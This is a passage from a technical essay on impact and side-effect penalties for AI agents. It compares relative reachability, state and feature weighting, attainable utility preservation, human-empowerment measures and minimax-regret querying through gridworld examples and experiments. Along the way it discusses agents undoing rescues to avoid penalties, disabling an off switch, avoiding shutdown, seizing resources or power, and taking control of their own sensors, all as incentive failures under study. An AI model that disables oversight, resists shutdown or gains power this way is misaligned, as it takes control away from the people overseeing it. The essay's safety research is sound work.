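- If the agent has destroyed the canister, the penalty is 0.33 because the two gas-filled states are reachable from the baseline but not from the current state.

The agent therefore incurs a penalty for permanently preventing the disaster and none for letting it happen.

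Discounting creates another danger even if the agent only repairs the valve. By default the gas is already in the room, but after the repair the agent would need one step to release it. With γ = 0.9, this makes the gas-filled states slightly less reachable and produces a penalty of about 0.03 per step. The agent can remove that penalty by releasing the gas. If it receives the reward for the repair only once, it has a reason to collect the reward and then open the canister. Agents in the conveyor-belt experiment similarly rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt.

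On AXRP, Krakovna suggested preventing this kind of reversal through the task reward. In the experiment, the agent would be rewarded for every state with an intact vase instead of once for the rescue. Here, it would be rewarded for every step in which the gas stays contained. Lindner and colleagues object that continuing rewards give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down, and that a reward large enough to prevent the reversal may also make the agent ignore other side effects.

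With this baseline, ordinary damage can also go unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if doing nothing would crash a car, an agent that spills coffee in it incurs no penalty. They suggest using a safer default, such as following the road, but note that a default that doesn't depend on the task is hard to define.

### Giving disasters zero weight

The simplest fix is to give no weight to states that people regard as catastrophic. The forum post *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* suggests a similar approach, limiting the loss of reachability of "preferable states". It argues that keeping an agent able to pursue the right goal may be easier than guaranteeing that it learns to do so.

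In the six-state room, the designer gives the two released states a weight of 0 and each of the other four a weight of 1/4. Releasing the gas makes those four states unreachable, so its penalty rises to 1. The penalty for destroying the canister falls to 0.5, all for losing the two sealed states. This remaining penalty may be reasonable if someone needs the gas, for example to fumigate a warehouse.

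If nobody needs the gas, the designer can treat "sealed" and "destroyed" as a single safe condition, which counts as reachable if the agent can reach either one. There are then two safe states, one with the vase intact and one with it broken, each with weight 1/2. Destroying the canister leaves both states reachable, so the penalty is 0.

Besides merging the two conditions, the designer has to remove the weight from the gas-filled states. If the two safe states and the two gas-filled states each had a weight of 1/4, destruction and release would each lose two states and tie again at 0.5.

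The table compares these choices with negative weights, which would go further and count making a disaster unreachable as a gain.

| Weights | Break the vase | Destroy the canister | Release the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Zero on released states | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Zero on released states, with sealed and destroyed merged | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| −1/2 on each released state, 1/4 on each other state | 0 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

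Zero weights also help in the room with the faulty valve. The agent is no longer penalized for destroying the canister before it leaks, or for a repair that makes a gas-filled room take slightly longer to reach. It therefore has no reason to release the gas after collecting its reward. But doing nothing still has a penalty of 0, so an agent with no relevant task has no reason to prevent the leak.

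In that room, zero weights also leave the vase unprotected. Only the two gas-filled states are reachable from the baseline, and both have zero weight. Even if the agent repairs the valve as part of its task, it can then break the vase without penalty. With equal weights, the penalty would be 0.17.

A similar problem arises after a first disaster. Suppose there are two canisters, and the designer gives weight only to states with no gas anywhere. Releasing gas from the first canister raises the penalty to its maximum of 1, so releasing it from the second adds nothing. If all states have equal weight and the description includes nothing else, the first release has a penalty of 0.67 and the second adds 0.22. To discourage the second release, the designer has to give some weight to states in which only one canister has released its gas, even though those states are already terrible.

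### Negative weights

A designer who wants the agent to prevent disasters might give catastrophic states negative weights. In the last row of the table, destroying the canister makes two sealed states, weighted 1/4 each, and two released states, weighted −1/2 each, unreachable. The penalty is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the agent gains 0.5β at every step after destroying the canister, whether or not anyone asked it to destroy it.

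These gains continue until the task ends, so the agent may also have a reason to work slowly. If the agent loses 1 point per step and β is above 2, it gains more than it loses with every additional step.

Breaking the vase now has a penalty of 0, because it makes one gas-filled state unreachable along with two harmless ones. Once the gas has been released, breaking the vase lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.5. All four harmless states are already unreachable by then, so the only other state that becomes unreachable is the gas-filled room with an intact vase.

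Negative weights invalidate the earlier proof that an agent with no task does best by following the default course. In a deterministic world, the bonus for a goal g, min(R(c; g), R(b; g)), can never exceed R(b; g), which is what the default earns. Multiplying both by −1/2 reverses the inequality:

−½ · min(R(c; g), R(b; g)) ≥ −½ · R(b; g)

The agent can now do better than the default by making g harder to reach. Ignoring β and the timing factor D, the default in the six-state room scores 4 × 1/4 − 2 × 1/2 = 0. An agent that destroys the canister can reach only the two destroyed states, so it scores 2 × 1/4 = 0.5.

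Smaller negative weights do not restore the guarantee. With −1/4 on each released state, the penalty for destroying the canister is 0, so an idle agent in the original room has no reason to do it. But if the valve is faulty, destroying the canister loses only the two gas-filled states compared with the baseline, and the penalty is −0.5. A designer would need to know what happens by default in each environment to choose negative weights that never reward unrequested action.

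People may want an agent to destroy a leaking canister unasked, but the same weights would also reward it for destroying a fumigator's sealed canister, or removing any other object the agent could use to cause a disaster. In a note read out on AXRP, Krakovna warned that an incentive to interfere could lead an agent to take control of its environment and stop people from eliminating options. Negative weights create a similar incentive, but to eliminate options that people may want to keep.

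A designer can discourage the agent from making a disaster more reachable without rewarding it for making one less reachable. Let K be the set of catastrophic states, and give each state k in K a positive number v_k. The designer removes these states from the original sum and adds

Σ_k v_k · max(R(c; k) − R(b; k), 0)

This term is positive only if the agent has made a disaster more reachable than it would have been by default. With v_k = 1/2 for each gas-filled state, an agent that blocks the disposal crew incurs a penalty of 1. Destroying the canister doesn't increase this term. The total penalty can never be negative, so an agent with no task still does best by following the default. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing all changes in reachability, including increases, can stop an agent from making desirable improvements. Restricting the extra penalty to catastrophic states would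 avoid much of this problem, although someone would still have to identify those states.

The bonuses proposed by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show the same distinction between avoiding harm and helping. Suppose a resident assigns a value of 0.9 to a room with a sealed canister, 1 to one with a destroyed canister, and 0 to one full of gas. A bonus equal to the value of the final state rises by 0.1 if the agent destroys the canister and falls by 0.9 if it releases the gas. If the bonus is capped at the value of the starting state, it still falls by 0.9 for release but does not rise for destruction, so it discourages harm without encouraging help. Neither bonus needs negative weights, because the gas-filled room already has a low value. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that even the capped bonus may allow an agent to do some harm and offset it with just enough good.

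### What the agent can reach and what people can reach

All these calculations count the states the agent can reach, which may differ from those people can reach. Suppose the agent gives the only key to the canister to a responsible person, who keeps the canister sealed. The person can still release the gas or have the canister destroyed, but the agent can no longer do either, so it loses access to four of the six states. With equal weights, the penalty is 0.67, the same as for releasing the gas. If the agent instead has its own key and takes away the person's, it can still reach all six states and incurs no penalty.

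Negative weights do not solve this problem. With a weight of −1/2 on each released state, handing over the key has a penalty of −0.5, the same as destroying the canister. The agent has given up its ability to release the gas, but the canister is as dangerous as before if the person is less responsible than the agent predicted.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticize reachability penalties for measuring lost options "from the agent's perspective rather than measuring human capability". They propose an objective based on how many possible goals people can attain, which develops their earlier work in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025). For one person h in state s, their measure of power is

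I_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_h(s, g)^ζ

Here C_h(s, g) is the discounted probability that the person attains goal g, given how the AI and other people behave. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so the measure gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. If we ignore delays, someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power.

Suppose the goals are the six states of the room. A person who can bring about any of them has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. If the agent destroys the canister, the person can still choose between two states and has 1 bit. If the agent releases the gas and it kills the person, the only goal that counts is the one already attained, a gas-filled room with an intact vase, which gives 0 bits. The measure therefore ranks destruction above release without anyone labeling the gas as bad. For a robot that doesn't breathe, the two actions would be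 equally restrictive.

But destroying the canister still reduces the person's power by 1.58 bits, partly because the measure includes the goal of filling the room with gas. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires all possible goals to count equally, so the ability to cause a disaster has value.

Its value may be smaller once other people are included. The measure calculates each person's chances of success by averaging over the goals that others might have. Suppose a neighbour would die if the gas escaped, and the person with the canister is equally likely to pursue any of the six goals. Two of those goals involve releasing the gas, so the neighbour's chance of attaining any previously certain goal falls to 2/3. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham recommend, the neighbour loses about 1.17 bits. The objective gives more weight to people with little power, so if enough neighbours are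 at risk, their losses can outweigh the canister owner's gain.

The result depends on how the AI predicts people will behave. Heitzig and Potham allow its model to include social norms, which might make a release very unlikely even if someone wanted it. The AI would have less reason to remove the canister if it predicted that people would follow those norms. If it instead expected them to act on every possible goal, it might remove many ordinary dangerous objects.

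## Counting goals instead of states

So far, each goal in the six-state room has been to bring about one exact state, but people's goals are usually broader. Someone who wants flowers on the table needs an intact vase, but doesn't mind which way it faces. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) counts goals instead of states. It measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of goals. Turner argued that this removes the need to decide which states matter.

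### Attainable utility preservation

In AUP, the designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R_1, R_2 and so on. The agent doesn't pursue these rewards, but it estimates how well it could. Write Q_i(s, a) for the total discounted reward it would collect under R_i if it took action a in state s and did its best from then on. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, define the agent's reward at each step as

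r − β · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, noop)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, noop)

The numerator is the sum, over all the auxiliary reward functions, of the change in attainable reward from taking the action rather than doing nothing for one step. The denominator is the total reward the agent could attain after doing nothing for that step. Dividing by this total keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the rewards.

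Turner and colleagues motivate the idea with a factory robot whose designers have given it a faulty reward function that they expect to correct later. Spilling paint makes any objective that requires a clean floor harder to pursue, and breaking a machine does the same to any objective that uses the machine. The correct objective is probably among those affected, so a robot that preserves its ability to pursue many objectives will probably preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

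AUP also penalizes both gains and losses, and its baseline restarts at every step. Neither feature depends on counting goals. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer can penalize gains or ignore them, whether the penalty uses states or reward functions.

### One reward function for each state

Suppose the auxiliary set contains one reward function for each state s, equal to 1 in s and 0 everywhere else. If the agent can visit s only once in an episode, it receives this reward once, after N steps. Its maximum expected discounted return is therefore max E[γ^N], the discounted reachability R(c; s). If the designer also ignores gains, the average loss over these reward functions is relative reachability with equal weights.

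Without the restriction to one visit, an agent that can stay in s would collect the reward at every step. If it needs n steps to get there, the value would be γ^n/(1 − γ), which for γ = 0.99 is 100 times the reachability. β could offset this factor if the agent could stay in every state, but it can't stay in a state where a vase is in mid-air, so losing access to that state would count a hundredth as much as losing access to one where it can stay.

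### Turner's case for random goals

In online discussions, Turner said that outside a gridworld, relative reachability would require the agent to infer the state of the world from its observations, work out which other states it could reach, and measure how much any two states differ. Someone would also have to decide which states matter, and revisit that decision if the agent began to describe the world differently. Auxiliary rewards can instead depend directly on the agent's observations, so the agent needs only a model that predicts what it will observe, and nobody has to specify which states matter.

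This leaves the question of which rewards to use. Turner thought that a random set might do, for the following reasons:

1. An agent needs power to achieve almost any goal, in the sense of being able to act and having resources to act with.
2. An action that greatly changes the agent's power therefore changes how well it could pursue most goals, including arbitrary ones.
3. The average change over a random set of goals will be large for such an action.
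4. The catastrophes that an impact measure most needs to prevent involve an agent gaining power at people's expense.

If this is right, the content of the goals hardly matters. Turner suggested that even a single auxiliary reward for staying switched on might detect a dangerous gain in power. He considered this theory plausible but had not shown it to be true.

The claim that AUP is "not about state" confused several readers, including Krakovna, who asked whether the agent would receive the same penalty in every state. Rohin Shah explained that it would not, because an agent that had taken over the world could achieve far more goals and would incur a large penalty. The claim was that one can describe AUP's main effects without mentioning particular states. AUP discourages an agent from acquiring resources and making irreversible changes, because both affect many goals.

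The argument depends on penalizing gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that seizes resources becomes better able to achieve most goals, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. A designer could make relative reachability penalize gains too, but looking only at which states are reachable might miss some forms of power, such as the ability to reach the same states more reliably.

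### Krakovna's reply

Krakovna's concern about air molecules also applied to random rewards. Turner answered that a real-world version would not reward physical states, and asked whether her objection applied to a reward for staying switched on. She said it did not, because that reward is not random.

Her more general reply was about what happens when the description of the world becomes more detailed. Suppose people care whether a room contains a vase but not what colour it is. If the software starts to distinguish green vases from blue ones, an auxiliary function that rewards having a vase is unaffected, because it still rewards both. But a random function defined on the more detailed description may reward only green vases, in which case painting a vase could produce a penalty.

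Krakovna concluded that AUP is independent of the description only if its rewards are defined on the coarsest description that still captures every difference people care about. Relative reachability would have the same property if it used that description and counted sets of states, such as all the states with a vase. Finding this description requires information about people's preferences. A version of AUP without that information could therefore give the same penalty for kicking a precious bucket of water as for kicking a worthless one.

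Defining rewards on observations raises another difficulty because, as a participant in the discussion noted, an agent might achieve such a reward by taking control of its own sensors. This fits Turner's aim of measuring power, since controlling its sensors would help an agent with almost any such reward. But if the agent could show its camera any image it liked, breaking a vase would hardly affect which images it could obtain.

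### The distribution over goals

AUP gives each auxiliary reward function the same weight. If a designer draws 30 functions at random, the expected penalty depends on the distribution they come from, which plays the same role as the future task distribution F. Lindner and colleagues similarly note in their review that AUP still requires someone to specify which tasks the agent might later pursue.

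Suppose each random function in the six-state room assigns every state an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a seemingly neutral distribution. A very patient agent would go to the reachable state with the highest reward and stay there. With n reachable states, that reward averages n/(n + 1). Breaking the vase reduces the number of reachable states from six to three, so the average loss is 6/7 − 3/4, or about 0.11.

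This average depends only on the number of states the agent can still reach, so using random rewards ranks losses in the same order as simply counting those states. The table gives the average loss for the four descriptions of the room used earlier.

| What the description adds | Break the vase | Disturb the dust | Destroy the canister or release the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 | 0 | 0.19 |
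| Nine directions of the intact vase | 0.22 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Nine arrangements of the pieces | 0.003 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Ten patterns of dust | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The rankings change from row to row exactly as they did with equal weights on states. Destroying the canister and releasing the gas still tie. If the rewards attach to single observations instead, the same calculation applies to the images the agent can tell apart, so a sharper camera would change the weights.

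AUP's formula also creates weights that nobody chose. The fraction in the penalty is equal to

Σ_i ω_i · |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, noop)| / Q_i(s, noop)

where ω_i is the share of the total attainable reward that comes from goal i. The penalty is therefore a weighted average of proportional changes, with more weight on goals the agent can already achieve well. Multiplying every auxiliary function by 10 has no effect, but multiplying only one has. If 30 functions start with equal shares, that one's weight rises from 1/30 to 10/39, or about a quarter.

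Turner's argument about power does make the weights less important for some effects. Let ℓ_i be the change in how well the agent could pursue goal i. Moving weight from one goal to another matters only if the two changes differ, so the earlier bound on an error in the weights becomes

|d_w − d_w′| ≤ ½ · Σ_i |w_i − w′_i| · (largest ℓ_i − smallest ℓ_i)

If an action reduces the value of every goal by between 0.7 and 0.8, changing the weights can change the penalty by at most 0.1. But if breaking a vase makes some goals impossible and leaves the rest unaffected, the losses range from 0 to 1, and the penalty can fall anywhere in that range depending on the weights. Counting goals therefore largely solves the weighting problem for big changes in the agent's power, but not for damage that affects only a few goals.

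### Gridworld tests with random rewards

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one possible side effect:

- In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner, from which it can't recover it.
- In Damage, it can bump into a person who is walking back and forth.
- In Correction, it can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reaches the goal.
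- In Offset, it rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and can then put it back.
- In Interference, it can block a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agent received 1 point for completing its task. The experimenters also subtracted 2 points for the side effect in a score that the agent could not see. In each trial they drew 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then followed its learned policy 80% of the time for another 2,000. The AUP agents in the table used the values learned this way and planned with a perfect model of the world. The relative reachability agent also had a perfect model, but its auxiliary set contained one reward function for each state instead of the random ones.

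| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, penalizing losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with an inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Relative reachability failed two tests, but probably not because it counts states. In the other rows, AUP also failed Correction when it penalized only losses, and failed Offset when it used the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with their baseline and a penalty on gains. In the comparison by Krakovna and colleagues, the two measures did equally well in three worlds when both used a stepwise baseline.

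Correction best supports the argument about power, since an agent that avoids being switched off can achieve more under almost any reward. But the agent has to look far enough ahead. With a single auxiliary reward of 1 per step for staying on and γ = 0.996, disabling the switch adds 250 to the attainable value compared with being shut down. A one-step comparison shows a difference of only 1, because an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on its next move, and a version that used this comparison failed the test.

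About five random functions were enough for good results in Options. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the values of different goals rise and fall together, since otherwise they would have expected to need an enormous number of random functions to find one that discouraged side effects. A simpler explanation is that a handful of random goals is enough to detect a large loss of states, even if the goals have no common dependence on power. If an action makes half the states unreachable, each random function has a 50% chance of having its best state among them. The chance that none of five independent functions does is 1/32, or about 3%.

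AUP has a clearer advantage in computation. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, while AUP learns one set of values for each auxiliary reward function. This matters little in a world with dozens of states but a great deal in one with billions.

### SafeLife and a single learned reward

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells, and can easily wreck green patterns that its task reward ignores. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before they would work in such large, changing worlds.

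Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to SafeLife by replacing the random functions with a single learned one. Training took place in stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and stored what it saw.
2. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, learned to reduce each stored image to a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
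3. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain from different situations.
4. It trained on its real task with the AUP penalty for another 3.9 million steps, while β rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The side-effect score measured how much the green cells at the end of an episode differed from what they would have been without the agent. The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

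| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells in a static world | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These are substantial reductions for an agent that had no information about green cells. But in the three static tasks, a simple penalty on any change from the starting state reduced side effects about as much or more, though usually with a greater loss of task reward. In the task with random yellow cells, the agent with that simple penalty wandered around and usually earned nothing.

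The results offer mixed support for the claim that the content of the goals hardly matters. Turner and colleagues also tried a random function of a simplified image instead of the autoencoder's output. It roughly halved side effects in the task with random yellow cells, but helped less than the learned reward in the other three. In a separate test, four or eight auxiliary functions gave worse results than one, although adding functions had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. They could not explain this, but suspected that a single function worked because destroying patterns reduces the value of many goals at once.

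The main comparison also tested agents in the same worlds they had trained in, usually eight at a time. Side effects tended to increase with more worlds, though every version of AUP still caused fewer than the agent without a penalty.

### Later work

These are early results from small neural networks trained on simple games. In the later experiment by Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, AUP helped with most random future tasks in one gridworld but made little difference in another. A more recent test shows how a penalty that treats all goals alike can fail.

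Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, based their test on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal and can smash any vat it is next to. Some vats contain a trapped person. The penalty is the average loss of attainable value over a set of random reward functions, with gains ignored.

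In one world, the person's vat stood on the agent's shortest path. Without a penalty, the agent smashed the vat to save time, which freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. With the penalty, it freed the person in only 0.3% and left almost every vat intact. Rescues were just as rare in the other three worlds with a trapped person. The penalty, computed from random goals, counted the loss of the vat but gave the agent no reason to help the person inside.

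Tong and colleagues solved this by adding a second term, which evaluated the same random reward functions from the trapped person's position. The agent could estimate these values because it had been trapped in vats itself during training. With both terms, it rescued the person in at least 99.5% of episodes and still avoided smashing vats when nobody was inside.

Random goals were therefore useful once they covered the person's situation as well as the agent's. The original AUP protects only the agent's own abilities, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noted in 2021 and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also notes.

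### Goals as groups of states

Heitzig and Potham (2025) count the goals that people can achieve, where a goal is a set of states, any of which would satisfy the person. The goal of an intact vase, for example, includes every state in which the vase is intact, whatever the condition of the canister. The states in a goal must be unreachable from one another, which holds if they are all final states or all belong to the same moment. The person then achieves each goal at most once, so its undiscounted value is the probability of achieving it, and no goal gets more weight because of the units of its reward.

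As before, the sum ignores what each goal is about, so having clean water counts no more than having a purple bucket.

Heitzig and Potham considered using single states as goals but rejected this as too specific for complex worlds that people can only partly observe. They added that such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". The vase with nine directions has this problem because, if each state is a goal, the software creates new goals whenever it records more detail.

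With grouping, the reachability penalty in the six-state room is the share of groups that become unreachable. A group counts as reachable if the agent can reach any state in it.

| Groups | Break the vase | Destroy the canister | Release the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six states | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Vase intact, vase broken, canister sealed, gas released, canister destroyed | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
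| The same five, plus one for each direction of the vase | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Safe air with the vase intact, safe air with the vase broken, gas in the air | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The second row stays the same if the software starts to record the vase's direction, the arrangement of its pieces or the pattern of dust, because the new states join existing groups. Grouping therefore keeps the penalty the same when the description changes, as long as the list of groups stays fixed. The third row shows what happens if someone adds the directions to the list.

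In the last row, releasing the gas is worse than destroying the canister, although every group has the same weight. Whoever drew up these groups decided that a sealed canister and a destroyed one are equally acceptable, and that the vase's condition no longer matters once the room is full of gas. With these three groups, destroying the canister would reduce a person's power by 0.58 bits in Heitzig and Potham's measure, compared with 1.58 bits when each state was its own goal. Releasing the gas and killing the person would reduce it by 1.58 bits.

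Their measure also uses a logarithm, which keeps later breakages from counting less than earlier ones, as they still can with grouping alone. An axiom in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper requires power to add up across independent parts of the world when each goal combines one condition from each part. Suppose a room contains 11 objects, a person can break any of them, and each combination of intact and broken objects is a goal. If we ignore delays, the person has 11 bits of power, and each breakage removes exactly one. Under relative reachability, the eleventh breakage added only about a thousandth as much to the penalty as the first.

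The logarithm doesn't remove the effect of extra detail about a single object. If the nine directions the vase can face count as separate goals, breaking it reduces the person's power by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, instead of 1 bit.

In a small experiment, Heitzig and Potham placed a robot and a simulated person in a gridworld with a locked door between the person and their goal. The robot did not know the goal, so it treated each open cell as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Each possible goal includes all states in which the person is in that cell, wherever the robot and the key are. This grouping suits the task, but opening the door would have helped under almost any weighting of the cells on the other side.

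Outside a gridworld, somebody has to decide which groups of states count as goals. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal, so a designer can't leave disasters out of the count and can only limit their influence by putting many of them into the same goal. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the goals from what language models have learned about people's goals in general, which would avoid collecting data about each individual. The measure would still depend on information about people and on how finely the model divides up their goals.

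They warn that the method could go wrong because of the level of detail in the world model or the choice of possible goals, and that a convenient but inaccurate set of goals could lead to wishful thinking. They also suggest replacing the plain sum with an average weighted by how likely a person is to have each goal. The AI would update these probabilities as it learned more. An AI that learned quickly would behave more like an assistant serving the person's actual goals, while one that gave every goal equal probability and never updated would keep preserving options in general.

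## Restricting the count to chosen features

The simplest way to group states into goals is by feature, meaning one variable in a description of the world, such as whether a vase is intact. A designer can then weight each feature instead of each state, and give no weight to features that don't matter.

### Feature weights

Suppose feature i can take any value in a set V_i. Write R_i(c; v) for the reachability, from state c, of any state in which feature i has the value v. The penalty is then

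d(c; b) = Σ_i w_i · (1/|V_i|) · Σ_v max(R_i(b; v) − R_i(c; v), 0)

where v runs over the values in V_i and the feature weights w_i sum to 1. For each feature, the formula finds the average loss of reachability over its values and multiplies this by the feature's weight, so a feature can never add more than w_i.

In the room with the vase, the canister of poisonous gas and the ten patterns of dust, breaking the vase makes one of its two values unreachable. Disturbing the dust makes nine of its ten patterns unreachable, if the dust never changes again. Destroying the canister and releasing the gas each make two of the canister's three values unreachable. The table uses undiscounted reachability.

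| Weights | Break the vase | Disturb the dust | Destroy the canister | Release the gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 on each feature | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1/2 on vase and canister, 0 on dust | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The same, with no weight on the value "released" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A weight of zero solves the dust problem. When all states counted equally, an agent that had disturbed the dust broke the vase at every value of β. With the weights in the second row, breaking the vase adds 0.25 per step whatever has happened to the dust, and the agent walks around the vase if β is above 2.

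Counting features separately also prevents later losses from adding less to the penalty than earlier ones, which happens under relative reachability. If a room contains 11 breakable objects with equal feature weights, each breakage adds 1/22 to the penalty.

The second row still gives the same penalty for destroying the canister and releasing the gas. Raising the canister's weight would increase both penalties equally, so the designer also has to weight the values within the feature. In the third row, "sealed" and "destroyed" each have half of the canister's weight and "released" has none, so release is penalized twice as much as destruction. This takes more work than setting one weight per feature but far less than setting one per state. A world with 20 features of three values each has 60 values and about 3.5 billion states.

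Extra detail within a feature can still change the penalty. If the software records nine directions for the intact vase, breaking it loses nine of ten values and the penalty rises from 0.25 to 0.45. If it instead records nine arrangements of the broken pieces, the penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.05. The canister's penalties stay the same in both cases.

### Two eggs

Suppose a kitchen contains two eggs, and it takes one egg to make an omelette and one to make a cake. The designer gives weight to two features, whether there is an omelette and whether there is a cake. The agent then throws an egg away. It can still make either dish, but not both. Every value of each feature remains reachable, so the penalty is 0. A count over the four combinations of values would give a penalty of 0.25, because the combination with both dishes has become unreachable.

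Krakovna and colleagues argued that complex tasks often break down into simple ones, and gave the example of a task that needs two vases. The example works because keeping one vase whole doesn't use up the other, whereas the two dishes need the same eggs. Their method would still detect the missing egg if its goals were complete states, since one of those states contains both dishes, but not if its goals were single dishes.

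The designer could add the number of eggs as a third feature, but the agent would then also be penalized for throwing away an egg that nobody needed. The designer could instead add a feature for each pair of dishes, but 20 features make 190 pairs, and even pairs can be insufficient. If there are three eggs and three dishes, throwing one egg away leaves every pair of dishes possible but not all three. Counting features separately is only safe when the agent can reach any combination of the values it can reach individually.

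*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) compares a count of changed features with a count of lost goals. Its planner describes the world with features that are either true or false. One version looks for the plan that changes the fewest features not mentioned in the planner's goal, and another looks for the plan that blocks the fewest goals from a list that other agents might have.

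In one test, a robot truck leaves oil on every square it enters, and animals cannot cross the oil. The truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary plan changed 17 features and blocked all three of the animals' goals. The plan with the fewest changes cut this to 13 but still blocked all three goals, while the plan based on goals blocked only one. Counting changed features treats every oily square the same, even though cleaning the right squares can reopen a path.

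In a floor-tiling problem, minimizing changes reduced their number from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. In a storage problem, it kept open both goals that the ordinary plan had blocked. Klassen and colleagues note that a designer could give more weight to some features, such as whether a vase is broken. Such weights would help with the truck only if the designer knew which squares the animals needed.

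### Asking about features

A designer who doesn't know which features matter can let the agent ask the user. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features into those the agent knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it is unsure about. Until the user answers, the agent treats the uncertain features as forbidden. It considers only plans that keep every forbidden feature at its initial value throughout.

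This is a constraint rather than a penalty. In terms of weights, permitted features have zero weight and forbidden features have infinite weight, so no task reward can justify changing a forbidden one. The constraint also applies to changes the agent could reverse, such as opening a door.

In their main example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet and makes it dirty. The other routes go through a closed door, which the robot reaches by moving one box, moving a second box or taking a longer path around them. A third box and another door are out of the way. The robot doesn't know whether the user minds changes to any of these things.

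It first works out which features are worth asking about:

1. It supposes that it may change every uncertain feature, and finds the best plan. That plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. It supposes that the carpet is forbidden and plans again. The new plan moves the first box and opens the door, so both become relevant.
3. It repeats this for different combinations of forbidden features, adding any other feature that a best plan would change.
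4. It stops when no combination of the relevant features produces a new one.

The robot has four relevant features: the carpet, one door and two boxes. No best plan would touch the third box or the other door, so the robot never has to ask about them. It can also skip 11 of the 16 combinations of these features because the plans it has already found cover them.

To limit the interruption, the robot may ask only one question, about at most k features. It picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret (minimax regret), where regret is how much better the robot could have done with a different question of the same size.

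Suppose the carpet route takes 4 steps, the route that moves the first box takes 6, the route that moves the second box takes 7, the path around the boxes takes 9, and a long detour that changes nothing takes 12. The robot may ask about two features. The table shows the worst case for three of the six possible questions.

| Question about | Worst case | Steps after this question | Steps after the best question | Regret |
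|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Carpet forbidden, door and first box permitted | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Carpet and first box | Carpet forbidden, door and first box permitted | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Door and first box | Door forbidden, carpet permitted | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The other three questions have a worst-case regret of 6 or 8, so the robot asks about the carpet and the door. It can choose this question without knowing how likely each answer is. It also stays safe if it asks a poor question, because it still treats everything the user hasn't approved as forbidden.

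Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid. Each grid had ten carpets in random positions, and the robot didn't know which it could walk on. The method always found a question as good as the one found by checking every possibility, and took much less time than that check as k grew. A simpler method that added features greedily often did as well when k was small, but did worse when k was larger. The advantage was greatest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions worked well.

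These trials measured how well the robot chose its questions. They did not involve real users, and every carpet was already on the robot's list of features.

Users may also have conditional preferences. Someone might let the robot open a door if it closes it again, or might allow open interior doors only while the front door is shut. Zhang and colleagues extended the method to doors that the robot must return to their original position. But if permission depends on particular feature values or combinations of them, the robot may have to plan for as many cases as there are states. Zhang and colleagues suggest cautious simplifications, such as always closing the door even when the user would sometimes let it stay open.

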